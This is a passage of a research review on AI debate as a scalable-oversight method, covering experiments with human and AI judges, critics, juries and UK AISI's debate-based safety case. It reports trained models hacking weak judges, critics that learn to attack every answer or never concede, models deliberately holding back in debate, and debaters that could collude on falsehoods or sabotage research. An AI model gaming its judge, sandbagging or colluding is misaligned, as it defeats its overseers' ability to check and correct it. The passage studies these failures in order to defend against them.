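The first tests with language were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used hard questions from QuALITY, the reading test on which Guan and Hou later trained their small models. Debates with one turn didn't help people answer the questions, and neither did debates with two turns in a second experiment.

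Debate did better once the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't read. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges in that setting were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Their human judges were up to 88% accurate.

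A judge who can't see the passage has little evidence, so almost any quotation helps, and an opponent can supply quotations that the first debater left out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from finding evidence rather than from judging it better. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks. On tasks without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

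Both situations can arise in oversight. No judge has time to read the 99 studies, so the evidence in them is effectively hidden. In other cases, a judge has all the data from an experiment but doesn't understand the statistics.

### People who begin with an opinion

Carro and colleagues tested debate on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image biological molecules. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each containing a true one and a false one. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the false one.

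The study had 507 human judges in five experiments, but the main debate result comes from 92 of them. Each of these judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched to the true statement and four switched away from it.

Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead. Sixteen switched to the true statement and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The group's average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than it did after a debate (58 to 68).

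Before the debates, judges in the debate group chose the true statement less than half the time. Carro and colleagues had balanced the groups so that about half the judges held a false belief about the general topic, and those judges chose the true statement only 20% of the time. The group's accuracy would also have risen towards 50% if people had merely lost confidence in their first answers and guessed. But in that case about 41% of the switches should have gone from true to false, and only 17% did, so the debates do seem to have informed people.

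The size of the benefit is less certain. A final accuracy of 57.6% isn't far above chance, and with so few judges, the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could easily be luck. Among people who began with a false belief about the topic, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the false statement after the debate.

Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. Before the debate, 51% chose correctly, and afterwards 58% answered the new question correctly. People may have learned something about the topic as a whole, but a difference this small could also be due to chance.

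In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people have much stronger opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 sceptics to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim with scientific sources to cite, and the judges could ask them questions.

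Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. After a debate, sceptics were 69% accurate and people with mainstream views were 71% accurate. Accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy for people with mainstream views, but only five points higher for sceptics, a difference that might be due to chance. The difference was smaller for sceptics mainly because consultancy had helped them too.

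In both studies, people judged better after a debate, whether their opinions were weak or strong. However, one or two facts can settle most of the questions debated. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't require long chains of reasoning and that no subject experts checked the statements. Neither study shows how people would judge a debate about a technical argument whose steps they can barely follow.

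### A consultant who has to defend the wrong answer

Both studies used standard consultancy, in which the consultant has to argue for the false answer about half the time, and this strongly affects how consultancy compares with debate.

Rahman and colleagues report that judges were right at the end of 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth, and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. The 60% average therefore depends on how often the researchers made the consultant defend a falsehood. If the consultant could choose its own answer and people followed it just as readily, consultancy would match the 70% accuracy of debate when the consultant chose correctly about 70% of the time, and beat it if the consultant chose correctly more often.

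The fairer baseline depends on what a developer is worried about. If an AI system is trying to give correct answers, forcing it to defend false ones makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. If the system may be trying to deceive people, a baseline in which it argues for the truth half the time could even be too generous to consultancy.

One-sided conversations with an AI system can persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters, tried to change people's views on British policy. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI model, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a human persuader, depending on the group. Participants did not have to work out which side was true, so the study measured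 the influence of a single advocate rather than the accuracy of judges.

The AI models lost their lead over specially coached debaters when they had to write messages of human length at human speed. This is a reason for caution about experiments with very short turns, such as Carro and colleagues' study, which limited debaters to 100 words at a time. An AI system allowed to write several pages might be better at defending a falsehood.

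### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues removed the requirement that one debater argue for a false answer. An AI model called the proposer solves a problem and argues for its own answer. The same model, in the role of critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decides whether the answer is correct. The baseline is the same setup without the critic.

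The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that changes one grid into another. The judge could see everything, but a program could check its verdicts. The judge's score, from 0 to 100, averages how well it recognises correct answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. The table also shows how often the judge worked something out for itself before reaching a correct verdict.

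| Debater and judge | Problems | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
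| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. With simpler instructions for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, so the exact sizes of the gains shouldn't be taken too seriously. In the first three pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct answers about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the more useful kind of improvement for a developer who wants to use the verdicts as rewards, because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to repeat the mistake.

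Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. First, the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, an advantage we can call the critic-judge gap. Second, the judge has to check what the critic says. For example, if the critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the judge has to work through that input instead of just noting that the two sides disagree. Judges in the unsuccessful pairings checked much less once a critic had spoken.

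All five debaters were better at checking answers than at finding them, but this wasn't enough to ensure that their criticism helped. Two debaters' criticism didn't help because they were only about as good as the judge they were paired with, so they had nothing to add.

With only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis. In all five, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so we can't tell whether one alone would be enough. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer and had no reason to mislead anyone. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own. This is good if the critic is honest, but a judge who follows a capable critic this closely might do badly with a dishonest one.

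Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. The simplest useful procedure may therefore be to generate an answer, ask for one critique, and show both to the judge. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't provide the same benefit, so the critic wasn't helping just by adding more text.

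This is only weak evidence against recursive debate, because an objection about a failing input is already small enough for a judge to check. More rounds should matter when the first objection is too hard to judge, such as a critic's claim that a study's statistical model is wrong.

### Weaker models as judges

AI judges gained much less than people did from Carro and colleagues' debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, and three other large commercial models changed by about three points at most. Among small open models, Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, Llama-3.1-8B from 74% to 63%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 68% to 59%. Of these drops, only Gemma's was clearly too large to be chance.

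A likely reason is that these judges already knew most of the answers from their training data. The debaters had no hidden text, but they were still giving new facts to a person who had never heard of the topic. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief.

The models knew so many of the answers that debates had few mistakes to correct, so in further tests the researchers instructed half of the AI judges to hold a false belief, such as that nobody has built a working supersonic aircraft. The results varied widely between models. Among judges assigned a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 4% to 20% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8%. The instructions told each model to answer from its assigned viewpoint but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough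 reasons, so a low score may show only that the model gave more weight to the first instruction.

Rahman and colleagues had more success with a similar method. They gave their AI judges the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants, and the best version reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The two studies' results may differ because the assigned beliefs in the later study suppressed more of what the models knew. An AI judge that does well on facts from its training data may not do well on a new scientific result.

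Some small judge models' verdicts depended more on which side appeared first than on the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B, with no assigned belief, was right 83% of the time when the true side appeared first and 42% when it appeared second. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in both orders, so this preference lowers its average accuracy without favouring either side. A developer who showed each debate only once would get verdicts that depended heavily on the order.

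Differences in ability between judges and debaters may also explain why results vary. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, and also when judge and debaters were the same model. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that their results fit this pattern, since Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters and Gemma too far below them. But people did benefit from debate, even though they were presumably further behind the debaters than most of the AI judges. The explanation is also hard to test unless researchers measure the gap beforehand, because they could otherwise attribute almost any failure to a gap that was too small or too large. The critic-judge gap is easier to measure in advance, although Elasky and colleagues say it doesn't carry over neatly to debates with assigned sides.

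Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the effect of ability across many models. They fitted Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. They used the fitted ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability, if the overseer could work up through models of intermediate strength. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the study's three other games, which included spotting harmful behaviour hidden in code.

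Engels and colleagues note that a judge who picks a side at random in debate is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's success rate of 51.7% is therefore barely better than chance, and its large lead over the other games overstates its advantage as an oversight method.

The study's other results are more informative about debate. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges were more accurate, and more capable debaters didn't make the judge's task harder. On another set of yes-or-no questions, neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference. The debaters always argued against each other as instructed, so the study can't show what would happen if two advanced systems cooperated to deceive the judge.

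### Juries and votes

Carro and colleagues tested in different ways whether several judges do better than one. They first sorted individual judgments they had already collected into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate. By majority vote, the groups were right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. When confident judges were given more weight, the figures were 46% and 65%.

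Most of that improvement comes from the debate, not the vote. In the three experiments that supplied these judges, about 59% of individuals were right after reading a debate, so voting seems to have added roughly four to seven points. The groups existed only in the analysis, and none of the judges knew they were part of a jury.

In two of the experiments, human judges were right about 61% of the time after a debate, but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more. This gives some support to Barstad's plan to ask reviewers how sure they are, though only 28% of the judgments met that threshold.

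In another experiment, discussing the debate in small groups made people more confident but not more accurate, as the consultancies had. The groups talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, and average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In a version where each person talked with two AI models, accuracy rose by three points, which could be chance.

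Judges in AI juries risked conforming to the majority. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructing some to begin with the true belief and others with the false one. During discussion, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree on a verdict, 54% of minority judges and 5% of majority judges changed their answer, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Outnumbered judges switched somewhat more often when they were right than when they were wrong, although that difference could be due to chance.

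Increasing panels of the same model from three judges to seven made no reliable difference to final accuracy under any of the procedures. Discussion did help seven-judge panels built from different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. These judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas made the difference. The results fit the worry that copies of a model share blind spots, since a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the judges make.

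The AI judges' confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, because they tended to be more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief, whether or not those answers were true. A score-function that gave more weight to confident AI reviewers could therefore reinforce their existing beliefs.

### Experts who may change their minds

Debaters usually have to defend the same side until the end. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when they can concede. Two different AI models answer a question independently. If they disagree, they look for the point their disagreement depends on, and after each exchange either model can adopt the other's answer. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then gives the final answer.

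The test used 620 instances of difficult multiple-choice questions, from science and other fields, on which two models had disagreed and one of them was right. On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, 49.2% with an ordinary debate, and 57.0% when two experts made their cases without seeing each other's arguments. The judge scored under 20% without help, so even ordinary debate improved accuracy a lot.

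Judges did worse when the experts debated than when each expert gave a separate explanation. The collaborative method was successful, but its results reveal little about judging, because the experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The final accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the experts agreed on the correct answer. On these questions, always trusting the stronger expert in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the collaborative method.

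More capable judges did not benefit from the change, and scored about three points higher with debate. Jiang and colleagues think these judges can extract useful information from a dispute that only confuses a weak judge.

The method also depends on honest experts, and Jiang and colleagues assume that theirs follow instructions and reason reliably. Two systems that wanted to mislead the judge could agree on a falsehood, which is why Irving and colleagues made debate zero-sum. Honest systems can also share a wrong belief, a case the experiment excluded by using only questions on which the experts disagreed. For example, if both models accept the faulty survey behind 40 of the 99 studies, they will have no disagreement to resolve.

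### Debaters who believe what they argue

A debater that has to defend a false statement usually knows it is false. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied how much this matters. They had four models debate both sides of 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion on which the models gave consistent answers, with a weaker AI as judge.

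The models were more persuasive when they defended the view they already held. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. The second debater had a significant advantage when it could read the first one's latest argument before replying, so the later study with human judges had both debaters write at the same time.

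Since these questions have no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether judges reached the truth. But it suggests why debates about facts may look better in experiments than they would in use. If both debaters are copies of a model that argues less convincingly against its own beliefs, the side the model believes has an advantage. This helps the true side if the model's belief is correct, but helps the false side if the model is mistaken.

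The advantage may also depend on current models' training to be truthful. Carro and colleagues worried that two debaters trained this way would converge on the same position, so they required each debater to keep to one line of argument throughout. A model that defends a falsehood only because a prompt tells it to is a weak opponent, but one that has been rewarded for winning thousands of debates might argue equally well for either side.

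## Experiments that train AI systems against a judge

If debaters don't learn from the verdicts, a judge's mistake affects only one verdict. In training, an AI system is rewarded whenever the judge accepts its answer, so it learns to repeat whatever caused the mistake. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of a model's answers, and the other 1% are wrong answers in a style that the judge always accepts. In an experiment without training, the judge would appear excellent. But if the style is easier to learn than the task, training will make that style more common until the judge is wrong about most answers.

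An opponent can point out such answers. But it also earns its reward from the judge, and may find other errors to exploit.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that earlier attempts to train debaters had produced no significant gain in judges' accuracy, but that practice against copies of the same model did. The models debated questions from the QuALITY reading test and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This design can show whether judges pick the right side more often, but not whether training makes a model's own answers more correct, because the model doesn't choose which answer to defend.

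### Training with a critic

In a more realistic test, the model picks its own answer and a weaker judge supplies the reward.

Kenton and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind at Google DeepMind to test whether a critic reduces *reward hacking*, which is earning reward without doing the task well.

The tasks were mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The trained model was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the test problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

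One model played both sides, writing a solution as Alice and a short critique as Bob. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with the same kind of training without Bob, and at 74.7% with Bob. It peaked at 77.3% for a model rewarded for answers that really were correct, which gives a rough upper limit. Bob's critiques therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and that limit.

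The gain of two percentage points is small and comes from only four training runs with Bob and three without. The difference after accuracy peaked matters more. Without Bob, the judge's verdicts matched the true answers less and less, and accuracy fell while reward rose. One kind of manipulation appeared in about 90% of the model's answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that depends on stopping training at the peak is of little use.

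### What still went wrong

Bob learned to hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably the default result of debate training. They prevented it by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, but the limit also leaves Bob less room to explain a subtle error.

Bob was told to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned no reward. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training still brought her accuracy back to about the usual peak, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is a mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than an aim the model has learned.

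In another test, the researchers used the true answers to train Bob against fixed solutions. Bob learned to tell whether a solution was correct but was slow to learn how to convince the judge, so an honest debater may know the truth and still lose the debate.

The weaker judge needed more debate. When the researchers removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its assessment to 50 words, it became less reliable, even with critiques from Bob, which were often invented. Letting Alice reply raised its accuracy almost to that of the normal judge with Bob alone. A reply made no difference with the normal judge.

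The researchers also trained Alice without Bob but made her write numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. The researchers suspect that the format left Alice less capacity for the mathematics. The result suggests that presenting an argument in small steps is not enough to protect a judge. It wasn't a test of argument-networks, though, because the judge still saw the whole solution and nobody scored the steps separately.

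### Higher accuracy with a worse judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the harder problems of a standard mathematics test, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The trained model's accuracy rose more with a critic than without one, but less than when the reward was based on the true answers. When a copy of the original Qwen model was the judge, the methods did about equally well, because that judge was nearly perfect at the start.

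Meanwhile, the judges rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, and the weaker judge was the first to be swayed. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which reward the critic only for rejections and let it speak last. They suggest penalising false criticism or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, but don't know whether these changes would solve the problem or lead to subtler failures.

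Accuracy rose even as the judge got worse, probably because this training compares each answer's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. Most correct answers fail, but their average reward is still five times as high, so training favours them. This stops working if the judge rejects everything, or if it accepts some kind of wrong answer more often than correct ones.

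The second danger is greater without a critic, because AI judges err more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting correct ones. Wrongly accepted answers made up roughly 60 to 65% of the errors of the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026). They made up at least 70% of errors in 14 of 20 cases in the reviewed conditions of Elasky and colleagues' experiments. A trained critic pushes the judge toward rejecting answers.

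Wells and colleagues report results from one run of each method, and they had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the baseline. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems, so its reasoning had to be cut short to leave room for improvement.

It also isn't clear that the critic has to learn. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating many answers and keeping those the judge rated highest. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to hack, but also optimising the critic added no clear benefit. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, critics that didn't learn worked about as well as having no critic, or worse. Selecting from a model's existing answers puts less pressure on the judge than training does, because training can teach the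 model to write things it would almost never have written before. A fixed critic might therefore cope with selection but fail under training.

### The judge's skill or the gap

Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge was hacked faster. But weakening the judge also widens the gap between judge and model, so this result can't show whether the judge's ability or the gap matters. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two with 12 pairings of small models on school mathematics problems. The experiments used no critic, and the judge answered yes or no without reasoning.

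The table shows the seven pairings in which the trained model had half a billion parameters. The judge's skill is the chance that it initially gave a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one. The other columns show the change over 150 training steps.

| Judge | Judge's skill | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | 88.5% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 84.4% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
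| Llama, 8 billion | 84.2% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 82.9% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 76.2% | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 75.9% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 74.0% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

Across all 12 pairings, more skilled judges were fooled less deeply, with a correlation of −0.69 that was clearly different from zero. The correlation between judge skill and the gap was −0.30, which was not clearly different from zero.

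Wang also compared two pairings chosen in advance. Training fooled a three-billion-parameter judge, about six times the size of the model it judged, to the chosen degree after about 26 steps. It took 90 steps to do the same to a seven-billion-parameter judge about five times the size of its model. If the size gap determined how quickly training fools a judge, the first judge should have taken at least as many steps to fool as the second.

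This is evidence that a developer should measure a judge's skill on the task rather than rely on its size or its lead over the trained model. However, Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings can't formally separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it was about as good at the problems as that model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a judge far weaker than the system it oversees, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight.

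### Errors that judges share

Human judges also make systematic errors. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people judged debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a style of argument designed to exploit a common bias. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers used only manipulations that had changed at least one AI model's verdict, so a typical attempt might have a smaller effect. However, no debater had trained against human judges, which might make the effect larger. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

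If both debaters can exploit the same bias in a judge, its effects may partly cancel, but an error that favours one answer is harder to deal with. Suppose judges believe that a large survey is always reliable. Alice cites a large but faulty survey, Bob explains the fault, and the judges side with Alice. After many such debates, Alice learns to cite large surveys and Bob learns to stop objecting to them, because his correct objections never earn a reward.

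According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed theoretically that systematic errors like this could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be better than a single judge.

A vote among diverse jurors helps when a misleading argument works on only a minority of them. If an argument misleads each of three jurors 30% of the time, independently, it misleads the majority about 22% of the time. If the jurors are always misled together, the figure stays at 30%. If the argument misleads each juror 60% of the time, independently, a vote raises the figure to about 65%. Training, however, will favor arguments that work on the majority.

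Using different AI models doesn't guarantee such diversity. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that correlated errors left a panel of nine language models with the value of about two independent votes. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors all have correlation *ρ* are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when *ρ* is about 0.44, and at that correlation even a thousand would be worth less than 2.3. In the jury experiments without training, larger AI panels brought no reliable gain either.

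Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes changing the debate instead of the jury. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks up to that share of questions. During the debate, he may replace the human answer to any marked question with any answer he likes. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument would survive human errors on any set of questions up to that share.

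If each of the 99 studies has ten questions and ε is 1% of the 990 questions, Bob can replace nine answers and so make nine studies fail. Alice needs 50 studies to pass, so she can win only if at least 59 support the modelling assumption.

It is hard to decide which questions the 1% refers to. If it refers to all the questions people might be asked, the 990 about these studies could be a tiny part of the total, and Bob could replace every one. The researcher Wei Dai raised a similar objection in the comments. If the 1% instead refers to the questions that trained debaters produce, the developer knows what those questions are, but they may be strange ones on which people do unusually badly, even if people do well on ordinary questions.

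Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. Irving replied that experts with more time could check some of the answers. Otherwise, a developer could raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly. This second method finds the highest ε at which the system still makes progress, which may be too low to cover the errors people make.

### A safety case built on debate

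A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, returns something like a research paper, and is then reset. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgments.

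The first of the sketch's four claims is that training has brought the debaters close to their best play. Supporting this claim requires *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the system hasn't avoided successful strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. UK AISI says nobody yet knows how to get such guarantees. One idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and check whether the trained system is missing rewards it should be able to find. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have tried to create models that deliberately hold back on certain topics in debate, so that researchers can study the problem.

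The closest evidence from training comes from Kenton and colleagues, who matched earlier versions of Alice and Bob against later ones. Both seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through training, and neither showed clear signs of cycling between strategies. This suggests that training had settled, but it can't rule out that a better strategy existed or that the model was avoiding one.

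The second claim is that debaters playing this well make few mistakes. This requires a solution to obfuscated arguments, conclusions that don't hinge on tiny changes in the answers supporting them, and good human input. Kenton and colleagues' debates had two or three turns and never split a claim into sub-claims, so they didn't test the first two requirements. Guan and Hou trained models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol intended in the sketch, but the models learned little, even though the rewards closely followed the theory.

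Good human input requires that systematic errors be small, both in people's judgments and in the model that imitates people during training. UK AISI expects this to be among the hardest requirements to meet. The detective-story experiment is evidence that people's errors are not small, at least when the judges are untrained. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have studied the human judgments behind AI training far too little.

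The third claim is that the system stays honest in use because the developer keeps training it with the same debates. The DeepMind results support this claim more than they support any other part of the sketch. Continued training made the model worse without Bob, but accuracy held up through many further steps when Bob was included. This held only in mathematics and with a limit on Bob's words.

The fourth claim is that the remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster. UK AISI assumes that each mistake does as much harm as possible, and asks how many it would take to sabotage the research. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions, gets 0.1% wrong, and sabotage requires ten mistakes. If mistakes are independent, the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million. But the debate-trained model in the DeepMind experiment got about a quarter of its problems wrong. At that rate, 1,000 actions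 would include about 250 mistakes.

Mistakes may also come in clusters. A system that does everything right in 999 runs and everything wrong in the next also has an error rate of 0.1%. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the system to coordinate between runs, but UK AISI accepts that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems with shared weights and training data may make the same mistakes without intending to. The sketch includes a further check, which is to hold several debates about each finished paper and reject the paper if it fails any of them. This works well against random errors, but a bias that all the judges share could let a false paper pass every debate.

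The argument applies only to *low-stakes* settings, where a few mistakes do limited damage and the developer can correct them by retraining. If one action could cause a catastrophe, retraining would come too late, and the third and fourth claims would fail. UK AISI suggests that the system could propose many possible actions and apply the debate training to them before taking any, but expects this to solve only part of the problem.
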